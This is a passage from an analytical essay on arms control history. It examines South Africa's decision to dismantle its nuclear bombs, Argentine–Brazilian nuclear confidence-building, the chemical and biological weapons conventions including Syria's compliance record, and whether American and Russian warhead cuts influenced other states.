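South Africa began studying nuclear explosives for mining in 1969, and in 1974 its government turned the research towards weapons. De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, attributed the change to a Soviet threat in southern Africa and uncertainty about the Warsaw Pact's intentions. He said the Cuban build-up in Angola from 1975 reinforced the case. The build-up came too late to have prompted the weapons programme, but Cuban forces were in Angola when the government decided to produce weapons. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study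 of how other states tried to coerce South Africa, dates the approval of production plans to April 1978 and the target of seven bombs to July 1979, of which South Africa completed six.

It is hard to judge how seriously South Africa's leaders took the Soviet danger. In *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, Van Wyk and Möser (2019) quote the former defence minister Magnus Malan, who said that the Russians had the bomb and "we had the Russians in Angola". Liberman (2001), who drew on dozens of interviews with nuclear policymakers, concluded in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* that the threat was remote and that nuclear weapons were of limited use against it.

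The government planned to use the bombs to get American help, not to fight with them. If South Africa came under serious threat, it would first tell Washington privately that it had them. If no help came, it would announce them publicly and perhaps test one. "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running," said P. W. Botha, who led the country from 1978 to 1989. The plan depended on the Cold War because it needed both a communist threat and an American government willing to rescue an unpopular regime from it. The rescue was always doubtful. In January 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski warned that the United States would never intervene on the side of a white minority government, even against communists.

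The superpowers also tried joint enforcement. In August 1977 Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. The United States threatened serious consequences, and South Africa called off the test and denied any plan to build a bomb, but it continued its weapons program in secret. According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, South African leaders believed the threats but expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. Andre Buys, who later led work on nuclear strategy at the state arms company Armscor, described the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

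### Cuban troops for Namibia

South Africa also ruled Namibia, in defiance of the United Nations, and fought guerrillas who operated from southern Angola. It refused to leave Namibia while Cuban troops remained in Angola. Chester Crocker, the American assistant secretary of state for Africa, had been trying since the early 1980s to trade one withdrawal for the other. In 1987 South African troops and the Angolan rebels of UNITA fought Cuban and Angolan government forces to a stalemate around the town of Cuito Cuanavale, and serious talks followed in 1988.

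In July Angola, Cuba and South Africa agreed on the *Principles for a Peaceful Settlement in Southwestern Africa* (Wilson Center, 1988), which recognised the American mediation and named the permanent members of the Security Council as guarantors. In the final agreement of 22 December, reproduced in the United Nations' *Question of Namibia* (1988), South Africa committed to leave Namibia and cooperate in holding free elections there. Cuba promised to bring home about 50,000 troops, half by 1 November 1989 and the rest by 1 July 1991. The parties largely kept these promises. Namibia became independent in March 1990, and the last Cuban troops left Angola in May 1991.

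The Los Angeles Times' *Pact for Angola Pullout, Namibia Freedom Signed* (1988) reported that Crocker called Soviet support crucial at a preliminary signing in Brazzaville. Anatoly Adamishin, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, said that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted "to untie regional knots". Crocker had offered much the same trade for years without success, and the Soviet attitude was one of the main things that had changed, so his praise was probably more than the usual courtesy between diplomats at a signing ceremony.

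The military situation had changed too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Cuban Catch in Angola Peace Terms*, Moscow wanted the Cubans out soon, but Fidel Castro was in no hurry. He thought he could withdraw with honour only after helping to win Namibia's independence, and he sent reinforcements first. Adamishin (2001), in *The White Sun of Angola*, argues that this large Cuban effort led to the talks by making the war too expensive for South Africa. If he is right, Cuba's escalation contributed to the settlement, along with the restraint of its patron, the Soviet Union.

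Country Studies' *Regional Accord* points out that the settlement did not cover the war inside Angola. By American estimates, the Soviet Union gave the Angolan government about $1.5 billion in military aid in 1988. The United States gave UNITA about $15 million a year. Angolans kept fighting each other even as South Africa became safer.

### The decision to dismantle

P. W. Botha had a stroke in January 1989. F. W. de Klerk replaced him, first as party leader and then as president. The order of events after the talks began rules out some explanations.

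| Date | Events outside the nuclear programme | Decisions about the bombs |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | Talks on Angola and Namibia continue | A foreign ministry paper argues against nuclear deterrence |
| December 1988 | South Africa, Angola and Cuba sign the accords | The programme continues |
| 1989, under Botha | Cuban troops begin to leave | South Africa pays for new weapons laboratories |
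| September 1989 | De Klerk becomes president | He tells officials that the bombs will go |
| November 1989 | The Berlin Wall opens | Ministers meet and de Klerk orders an end to the programme |
| February 1990 | De Klerk legalises the African National Congress (ANC) and frees Nelson Mandela | He gives the final order to dismantle |
| July 1991 | The United States lifts its main sanctions | South Africa joins the NPT |

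In his March 1993 speech, de Klerk attributed the decision to the ceasefire in Angola, the accords, the end of the Cold War and better prospects for cooperation with neighbouring states. He said that in these circumstances a nuclear deterrent was superfluous and had become an obstacle to foreign relations. In a 2017 interview with Möser, he said the changed situation had "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of their arguments.

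This testimony is unusually direct, but de Klerk gave it years later and not all of it fits the dates. Waldo Stumpf of the Atomic Energy Corporation remembered de Klerk announcing in September 1989 that South Africa would dismantle its arsenal and join the NPT. If Stumpf remembered correctly, the opening of the Berlin Wall and the Soviet collapse in 1991 came too late to cause the decision, though they may have made it easier to carry out. The accords came early enough to be a cause, and half of the Cuban troops were due to have left by the time de Klerk gave the order in November.

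The accords alone didn't stop the programme. South Africa built another warhead as late as 1989 and was still funding research on smaller warheads that missiles could carry. A cautious government might have kept its existing weapons until the Cubans left, but it had less reason to expand the programme in the meantime.

The accords may also have helped by changing who had influence in Pretoria. In an unsigned paper of September 1988, the foreign ministry had argued that the supposed deterrent hadn't stopped ANC attacks or foreign sanctions, and that South Africa had no sensible target for a bomb in the region. It warned that even confirming that the weapons existed might provoke the superpowers to attack first. These arguments didn't depend on a Cuban withdrawal, but under P. W. Botha the military and intelligence services had sidelined the ministry. Van Wyk and Möser report that it regained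 influence through its leading part in the Angolan negotiations and because Botha's illness left a power vacuum. By 1989 Armscor had also lost interest in the bomb and saw a better future in satellites and conventional missiles.

### White rule, isolation and de Klerk himself

*I at Least Want to Be Guilty* accepts that the Soviet retreat contributed to disarmament but calls the end of apartheid the "proximate cause". On this view, white leaders expected majority rule and destroyed the bombs to keep them from Mandela and the ANC. A foreign ministry memo from November 1989 supports this, recording that the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the NPT quickly in case the ANC took power. Niel Barnard, the head of intelligence, later said the prospect of handing over the weapons was an important reason for dismantling them. He worried about Mandela's friendship with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya.

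Stumpf disagreed about de Klerk's motive. He thought de Klerk wanted to avoid complicating an already difficult transfer of power, and never got the impression that de Klerk feared the ANC would misuse the weapons. De Klerk never mentioned such a fear, but this is weak evidence that he didn't have one, because he was negotiating with the ANC in the early 1990s and had little to gain by admitting it.

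There is better evidence that de Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation. According to Stumpf, de Klerk told the September meeting that the country could regain international respect by releasing Mandela, moving to full democracy and giving up the bomb. The economy had grown by about 1.6% a year since 1975 while the population grew by 3%, so income per person was falling. In December 1989 de Klerk told his cabinet that South Africa could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but would face sanctions, sabotage and terror.

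American pressure contributed to this isolation, but American policy on the bomb had failed for more than a decade. In 1987 South Africa avoided suspension from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by offering to negotiate about the NPT, then continued its weapons program. In December 1989 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still had little to offer South Africa in return for joining the treaty while apartheid remained. President George H. W. Bush lifted the main sanctions on the day South Africa joined in July 1991, but all five conditions for lifting them concerned political reform.

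De Klerk's role is the hardest to assess. He won the party leadership by a narrow margin, and nobody knows what his rival, Barend du Plessis, would have done with the bombs. Liberman finds that politicians, rather than the nuclear bureaucracy, made the decisive choices to build the weapons and to give them up. He also finds partial support for explanations based on security, bureaucratic interests and international pressure, but says that their predictions overlap, so this case can't show which is right.

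The superpower thaw may also have contributed to the end of apartheid. When de Klerk announced in February 1990 that he would legalise the ANC, he cited the events in Eastern Europe. His government had long regarded the ANC as a tool of Soviet communism, and negotiating with it was less frightening once Moscow was retreating. The thaw could then have led to disarmament through domestic reform. But protest inside the country, foreign sanctions and debt would have put pressure on white rule anyway.

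### Joining the treaty and admitting the past

South Africa waited until it had finished dismantling the weapons before it joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Officials had also feared that right-wing opponents would call an earlier signature a sell-out. The government planned to admit that it had enriched uranium to weapons grade but deny that it had ever built a weapon. The first IAEA inspectors concentrated on accounting for the uranium. Stumpf recalled that they never asked about weapons, so officials never had to lie.

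The ANC and Washington suspected that South Africa was still hiding something, and the ANC demanded a full account. De Klerk gave one to parliament on 24 March 1993. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the next day, interpreted the speech as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad. The speech is therefore good evidence of what South Africa had built, but de Klerk had a political reason to present the decision to disarm as a sensible response to peace.

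The secrecy makes his motives harder to check. The dismantling plan included destroying the programme's documents, so historians rely heavily on other departments' surviving files and participants' memories.

Van Wyk and Möser credit South Africa's disarmament with strengthening the NPT and preparing the way for the 1996 Treaty of Pelindaba, which made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. De Klerk hoped other countries would follow South Africa's example, but no other state has since destroyed an arsenal it built itself.

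### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil reduced their nuclear rivalry without much help from the superpowers. Both had military governments in the 1970s, rejected the NPT as discriminatory, and developed ways to enrich uranium outside international inspection. Historians disagree about how firmly either government intended to build a bomb.

Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved before those between the superpowers did. In 1979 the two countries settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980, as détente collapsed, their military governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Civilian rule returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985. That November, presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu and promised to develop nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had held their first summit less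 than two weeks earlier and hadn't yet agreed on any arms reductions.

The two presidents then opened their most sensitive sites to each other. Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Alfonsín visited a Brazilian one at Aramar in 1988. Each government could see much of what the other was doing, and officials built personal contacts. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, in which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. A further agreement that year brought in the IAEA. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

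The United States influenced Argentina and Brazil by pressing suppliers to restrict sensitive technology, which made both countries' nuclear programmes more difficult and gave the two governments a shared grievance. They may have accepted wider inspections in the 1990s partly because they hoped for better access to technology and credit. But the superpowers weren't arming Argentina and Brazil against each other, so the end of the Cold War removed no important threat to either country.

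The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil was also easier to settle than most, because the two hadn't fought each other since the nineteenth century and neither had a finished weapon to give up. Their success shows that neighbours can reduce nuclear risk by themselves, but it is weak evidence that states with recent wars and existing arsenals could do the same.

### The four questions

The thaw between the superpowers preceded South Africa's disarmament. They signed their missile treaty in December 1987, a year before the Angolan accords and almost two years before de Klerk's order to dismantle the bombs. The Argentine–Brazilian settlement, by contrast, began too early for the thaw to have caused it.

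De Klerk cited the end of the Cold War and the accords. He was responding to a smaller threat and a chance to end South Africa's isolation, and nothing suggests he was copying the superpowers' arms cuts. Alfonsín and Sarney responded mainly to each other.

The end of white rule and a new president explain the timing of South Africa's disarmament better than the accords do, because the programme continued under P. W. Botha after the accords and ended soon after de Klerk took office. The accords still mattered, because de Klerk would have found it much harder to defend disarmament with 50,000 Cuban troops in Angola and no agreement to remove them.

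Other states reacted differently to the same Soviet retreat. The withdrawal from Afghanistan removed a danger on Pakistan's border, but Pakistan kept its nuclear programme because its main worry was India. North Korea lost a protector and, by Verdier's account, sped up its programme. South Africa was in the most favourable position of the three, because the Soviet Union had supported its enemies and South Africa had no local nuclear rival.

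## The ban on chemical weapons

Unlike South Africa's disarmament, which involved one government, the ban on chemical weapons involves nearly all of them. In 1989 and 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to show each other their stocks of chemical weapons and destroy most of them. A treaty banning them worldwide opened for signature in January 1993, and by November 2026 it had 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Only four members of the United Nations remain outside it. This looks like the closest thing to a worldwide cascade in the history of arms control, though the weapons were also easy to give up because they had little military value.

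### Two possessors go first

The 1925 Geneva Protocol outlawed the use of chemical weapons in war but let states make and store them. Talks on a full ban began in Geneva in the late 1960s and made little progress for years, mainly because states disagreed over inspections. In the 1980s Iraq gassed Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens, which made a ban more urgent.

In September 1989 the American secretary of state, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In the first phase, each government would tell the other how much chemical agent it had, what kinds, and where, and let the other visit some sites. In the second, each would provide a detailed inventory for the other to check. According to FAS's *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), the first phase ended in February 1991,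 but the two sides didn't exchange the detailed data until June 1994, after which each could make five inspections. By then the global treaty had been open for signature for more than a year, so only the first phase could have influenced its text.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev went further on 1 June 1990. Under the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1990), both countries would stop producing chemical weapons, start destroying them by the end of 1992, and hold no more than 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002. Once a global ban was in force, each would cut its stockpile to 500 tons within eight years. A special conference would then decide whether enough states had joined the ban for each country to destroy its last 500 tons.

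That decision needed a majority of the states at the conference, including every state present that had declared a stockpile before the end of 1991 and joined the treaty promptly. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore each veto the destruction of their own last weapons. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Bush administration wanted to keep this reserve, about 2% of the American arsenal, until every capable state had joined. The Soviet Union had favoured complete elimination but accepted the reserve in return for an end to American production.

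The reserve was supposed to pressure holdouts, but many states without chemical weapons saw it as another unequal bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1991 Bush dropped the reserve and promised to destroy the entire US stockpile. The bilateral agreement never came into force.

Negotiators in Geneva finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and 130 states signed it at a conference in Paris the following January. It needed 65 ratifications to take effect. Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996, when neither the United States nor Russia had ratified. The US Senate approved the convention days before it entered into force on 29 April 1997 with 87 members, and Russia joined that November. Membership reached 151 by the spring of 2003 and 190 in October 2013. The United States and Russia, the leading possessors of chemical weapons, were the first to promise restraint,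 but dozens of other governments ratified the convention before either of them did.

Eight members declared stockpiles, totalling about 72,300 tonnes. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together some 94% of the total. Both missed their deadlines by years. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017, and the United States became the last of the eight to finish in July 2023, as Wyoming Public Media's *The world is officially 'free' of chemical weapons. Here's what that means* (2023) reported. Measured in tonnes, nearly all of the disarmament came directly from these two states giving up their own weapons.

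### Why other states joined

In the terms of Verdier's model, states were easier to persuade to join the chemical weapons ban than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because a state gains little by arming itself with chemical weapons. A prepared army can protect itself with masks and suits, and the wind can blow gas back at the side that released it. Most states also had no chemical weapons and no plans to get any, so a modest inducement was enough to get them to join.

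The convention places the same obligations on every member, so a government that joins gives up nothing that the United States or Russia may keep, and any rival that joins must accept the same terms. India has always rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but it ratified the chemical convention in 1996. The next year it declared about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, although it and Pakistan had jointly declared in 1992 that they had none. It finished destroying the stockpile in 2009. Indian officials often praise the convention for treating all states alike. But India was giving up a weapon of doubtful use while keeping the option of a nuclear one, so equal treatment probably explains only part of why it accepted one treaty and rejected the other.

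Inspection makes it harder for members to cheat. They must declare their weapons and certain chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and routinely visit the plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it.

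As with nuclear weapons, inspection reassures a state that is willing to do without chemical weapons as long as its neighbour does too. The American–Soviet trials gave American inspectors practice that FAS says was useful "to some extent" for the convention.

The same inspections can put off a government with other secrets. Israeli officials have worried that a hostile state would use a challenge inspection to get into Israel's nuclear site at Dimona. The danger seems modest, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. That also makes it hard to say how much the power to request one deters anyone.

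The Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade with non-members, which makes it expensive to stay out. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Members may not sell non-members anything on Schedule 1, which covers warfare agents and their closest ingredients. Since 2000, the convention has also banned trade with non-members in Schedule 2 chemicals, which include ingredients that have some industrial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, and non-member buyers must certify that they will use them peacefully.

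The penalty grows as more states join. An outsider can easily find another seller if members supply 30% of the restricted chemicals on the world market, but may not find one if they supply 95%. Each new member gives the remaining outsiders a stronger reason to join, and a large chemical exporter adds more pressure than a state with a large arsenal. The trade limits even helped to bring in the United States. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the convention, and lobbied for it. But trade limits hardly matter to a country without a chemical industry, and they haven't been enough to bring in Egypt or Israel.

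### The states that stayed out

The four states outside the treaty are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, says it has no chemical weapons and seems to have stayed out because of civil war and weak administration. North Korea is more dangerous. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated the North's stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes, and in 2017 two women used the nerve agent VX to kill the North Korean leader's half-brother at an airport in Malaysia. The treaty removes American chemical weapons, but it does not limit the American and South Korean forces that North Korea fears more.

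Egypt, which used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, has refused to sign the convention until Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Equal rules for one kind of weapon can leave states unequal overall. Egypt objects that Israel would keep its nuclear weapons while Egypt gave up the only mass-casualty weapon it might have to set against them. Egypt had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 without getting Israel to follow, and was reluctant to make a second concession with nothing in return. Its position may be partly a bargaining tactic, since it has long campaigned for a Middle East free of all such weapons. Either way, nothing the United States and the Soviet Union did to their own chemical stockpiles addressed Egypt's objection.

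Other Arab governments faced the same Israeli arsenal but gradually abandoned Egypt's position. Saudi Arabia and Jordan joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s, Libya in 2004 and Iraq in 2009.

Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but hasn't ratified it, citing its neighbours' chemical weapons. The removal of Syria's declared stockpile in 2014 provided a rough test of that explanation. Israel stopped distributing gas masks to its citizens that year, which suggests it believed the threat had fallen, but it still didn't ratify. Egypt remained outside the convention, and Israel's worries about inspection hadn't changed.

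### Syria joins and keeps some weapons

Syria long took a position similar to Egypt's. Then, on 21 August 2013, during the Syrian civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta. They killed at least 1,144 people, according to a count cited in Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. President Obama threatened air strikes. In mid-September the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for removing Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention. Both powers pressed it to join, and the aim, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), was to avoid the air strikes.

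The United States and Russia enforced the ban jointly in Syria. The United States threatened force, and Russia, as Syria's patron, persuaded it to give up its chemical weapons. Uzumcu (2024), who ran the OPCW at the time, recalled that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into a fund for the mission.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. By then Russia had annexed Crimea and its relations with the West had collapsed. The removal continued anyway, so joint enforcement can survive a serious dispute for a few months, at least when both sides want to finish a job they have started.

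Chemical attacks in Syria continued after the government promised to give up all its sarin. Syrian forces were using chlorine as a weapon by 2014. Countries may keep chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, but the convention forbids using it as a weapon. The OPCW's investigators later blamed Syria's air force for a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zita in October 2016, which injured 35 people, according to The Syrian Observer's *Syria Advances in Eradicating the Chemical Weapons Legacy and Deepening International Cooperation*. In April 2017, more than three years after Syria's promise, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people.

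Inspectors found inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. But Russia blocked the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW investigation in 2017, and the OPCW's members waited until 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights. Detection deters a client state much less when that state expects its patron to prevent punishment.

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, the OPCW still didn't accept Syria's original declaration as accurate and complete. Inspectors had reported 26 problems since 2014, and 19 remained unresolved. More than 100 undeclared sites might have had some part in the programme, and a team had just found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

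Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reported that Syria corrected its declaration in June 2026 and regained its rights on 9 July. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* points out that the bombs were unfilled, so this was a modest practical step. In early November inspectors found what they believed to be more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's (2026) *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

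The progress of 2026 came mainly from a new government in Damascus, which had strong reasons to expose its predecessor's crimes. Agreement between Washington and Moscow contributed little. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reported that in September Russia's ambassador to the United Nations was still questioning the findings against Assad's government. American policy may have encouraged the new government, since Washington announced in July that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

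### Biological weapons without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and that a cheap weapon of mass killing would mostly help weaker states. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It treats all members equally, as the later chemical convention does. However, it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

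The Soviet Union signed the convention and helped to sponsor it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992. Many Soviet officials apparently never believed that the Americans had ended their own programme. Without inspections, the United States could not convincingly show that it had, and the Soviet Union ran little risk of exposure.

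So a core state's example failed to restrain even its main rival. It was more effective at attracting members to the biological convention, which now has almost as many as the chemical one. The biological convention has neither inspections nor trade penalties, so these can't be necessary for wide membership. They may have sped it up, since the chemical convention reached about 150 members in six years and the biological one took nearly thirty. The end of the Cold War probably helped too, because governments were joining many kinds of treaties in the 1990s.

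Inspectors can't guarantee compliance either, as Syria showed. But they destroyed most of what Syria declared within about a year, and from 2014 they recorded doubts about the rest. By contrast, the Soviet biological programme continued for almost two decades before the government admitted to it.

### Disputes over compliance

Britain now calls Russia the gravest threat to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. It says Russia very probably killed Navalny with the toxin epibatidine in 2024. It also endorses a Ukrainian report that Russian troops use riot control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield. Police may legally use these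 agents, but the convention forbids them as a method of warfare. Russia denies breaking the convention.

Such accusations don't automatically lead to an OPCW investigation, because the organisation's staff cannot start one themselves and must wait for member states to act, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Those members are increasingly divided. A senior Chinese diplomat, quoted in China Daily (2025), complained that votes were replacing the tradition of consensus. China also has a grievance against Japan, which has missed four deadlines for destroying chemical weapons that its army left in China during the Second World War, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

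Britain has also argued that violations by a powerful state can raise the risk elsewhere. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, it warned that unanswered Russian violations would embolden others, and said the effect was already visible in the growing number of allegations elsewhere, particularly in Sudan. This is plausible, but the statement gives no evidence that anyone in Sudan was influenced by Russia. The combatants in Sudan's civil war have their own reasons to use chemical weapons, and Syria was using them years before the attack in England.

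### The four questions

The American–Soviet agreements came before the convention, but negotiators in Geneva had already been working on one for two decades, and the United States had presented a complete draft in 1984. The thaw in relations mattered mainly because it ended Soviet resistance to intrusive inspection.

Decision makers in other countries responded to the proposals of the two leading possessors of chemical weapons, most clearly by objecting to the 2% reserve. They wanted equal rules, and got them only after Bush gave up the reserve. India's praise for the convention is consistent with this. Egypt responded to Israel's nuclear weapons rather than to those proposals.

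The low military value of chemical weapons explains much of the outcome about as well as superpower restraint does. Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s also frightened governments into wanting a ban, regardless of what Washington and Moscow did. But the two superpowers still mattered, because they held 94% of the declared stockpile and few states would have accepted a ban that left it untouched.

The six other states that declared stockpiles gave them up in different circumstances. Iraq had been defeated and occupied, Syria faced air strikes, and Libya was trying to escape isolation. Albania had rediscovered a stockpile left by its communist government. Only India and South Korea joined with usable weapons and without such pressure, so of these six states, they are the best candidates for having followed the example of the United States and Russia.

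## American and Russian warhead cuts and what other states did

The United States and Russia eventually destroyed all their declared chemical weapons. They never set a date for eliminating their nuclear weapons, but since 1986 they have cut the number available for use by almost nine-tenths. If restraint spreads by example, cuts this deep should have affected other arsenals. Britain and France made smaller cuts, but China and Israel built more weapons, and India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers.

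### Who cut, who grew and who entered

The table gives the number of warheads in military stockpiles. The 2026 figures are Kristensen and Korda's estimates, and the earlier figures are rounded estimates of the same kind.

| State | 1986 | 2010 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (Soviet Union in 1986) | 40,200 | 5,200 | 4,400 |
| United States | 23,300 | 5,100 | 3,700 |
| France | 355 | 300 | 290 |
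| United Kingdom | 350 | 225 | 225 |
| China | 220 | 240 | 620 |
| Israel | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| India | 0 | 60–80 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 70–90 | 170 |
| North Korea | 0 | a few at most | 60 |
| South Africa | a few | 0 | 0 |

The world total of nuclear warheads, including retired ones, fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the fall happened in the 1990s. The number available for use is rising again, and the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

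The other nuclear-armed states' combined total hardly changed while the United States and Russia were cutting fastest. They held a little under 1,000 warheads in 1986 and about 1,000 in 2010. Their total has since risen to 1,645, and China accounts for more than half of the increase.

The table leaves out three states that inherited nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet warheads on their territory, including about 1,900 long-range ones in Ukraine. The United States and Russia jointly pressed them to give these up, and Ukraine got reactor fuel, money and security assurances in return. All the warheads had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. This was the most effective case of joint enforcement, and it removed far more warheads than India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea combined own today. Russia broke its assurances to Ukraine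 when it seized Crimea in 2014, so another state might be harder to persuade to give up its weapons.

The table can't show whether other states followed the superpowers, because it doesn't include what they would have built otherwise. It would list 190 warheads for India whether the American and Russian cuts had persuaded India to stop there instead of at 300 or had made no difference. The superpowers also started with so many warheads that their cuts put little pressure on other states. China, with 240 warheads, had no obvious reason to copy a country that had just come down to 5,000.

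Britain and France had built their weapons mainly to deter the Soviet Union, and they cut their arsenals when that threat receded. India and Pakistan were arming against nearer rivals, who remained after the Cold War ended. This suggests that governments responded more to their own adversaries than to the superpowers' example.

### How disarmament might discourage proliferation

The linkage argument allows for more than imitation. Governments that resent broken promises can decline to enforce the rules, which is the indirect route. Knopf's Belfer Center brief also describes a direct route, in which a nuclear power's actions, such as adopting a threatening posture, lead another state to seek the bomb.

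Knopf considers five ways that disarmament by nuclear powers might affect what other states do. The first is security, since a state that fears a nuclear power may care what that power does with its arsenal. The second is bargaining within the NPT, where states may offer less if they think others have broken their side of the deal. The third is norms, because it is harder to condemn a weapon that the great powers treat as normal and useful. The fourth is domestic politics, where disarmament abroad could help opponents of a weapons programme. The fifth is psychology, because people who feel cheated sometimes refuse to cooperate even when refusing hurts them.

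Knopf finds counterarguments in each of the five, but none that holds everywhere. A common one is that states seek nuclear weapons because of regional rivals, so the great powers' arsenals are irrelevant. But the regional rival is sometimes a recognised nuclear power, as China is for India. Knopf concludes that some linkage probably exists and that its strength varies. This doesn't quite follow, because an objection that fails in one case leaves room for a link there but doesn't show that there is one. His practical conclusion is more cautious. He expects a renewed commitment to disarmament to have a modest effect, not to solve every problem with the treaty.

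Critics often reply that the United States and Russia have already made huge cuts and got little in return. Knopf answers that non-nuclear states judge disarmament less by warhead numbers than by policies which suggest that the nuclear powers intend to give up the weapons one day. In 2000 the members of the NPT agreed on thirteen practical steps toward disarmament, and Knopf thinks American ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would be an especially strong signal.

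This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument harder to test. If a cut of more than 80% doesn't count as disarmament, its disappointing results can't count against the linkage argument. The argument then depends on what happened when the nuclear powers did something other states had asked for.

A test ban was one such request, and the record there is better. In May 1995 the members of the NPT extended the treaty indefinitely and, in the same set of decisions, called for a complete test ban by 1996, which the nuclear powers finished negotiating on time. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and France and China stopped in 1996 after final test series. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has openly done so since. Restraint on testing therefore spread further than restraint on numbers, although computer simulations and old test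 data had also made testing less necessary for the established powers. The permanent extension wasn't purely a reward for disarmament, since Arab governments also obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

### The American review of 2010

In April 2010 the Obama administration published a Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of what American nuclear weapons are for. In it, the administration promised not to use or threaten to use them against non-nuclear states that kept their obligations under the NPT, and ruled out new tests and new warheads. Two days later the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Obama's officials hoped these steps would win more support for non-proliferation, which makes the steps an unusually deliberate test of the linkage argument.

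*Arms, Disarmament, and Influence*, a 2011 collection of studies edited by Scott Sagan and Jane Vaynman, examined how foreign governments reacted to the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review. Some non-nuclear governments saw the review as progress and became a little more cooperative, and US allies were mostly content with it. Other nuclear-armed states, apart from Britain, made few changes to their own nuclear doctrines.

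Two countries did take identifiable steps. Britain gave non-nuclear states a similar assurance later in 2010 and said it would reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. Indonesia, one of the countries that must ratify the test ban before it can take effect, had planned to wait for the United States to ratify first, but it dropped that condition in 2010 and ratified in 2012. But the US Senate still hasn't ratified the ban. Kristensen and colleagues think the British reduction never happened, and in 2021 the British government raised its ceiling to 260 warheads.

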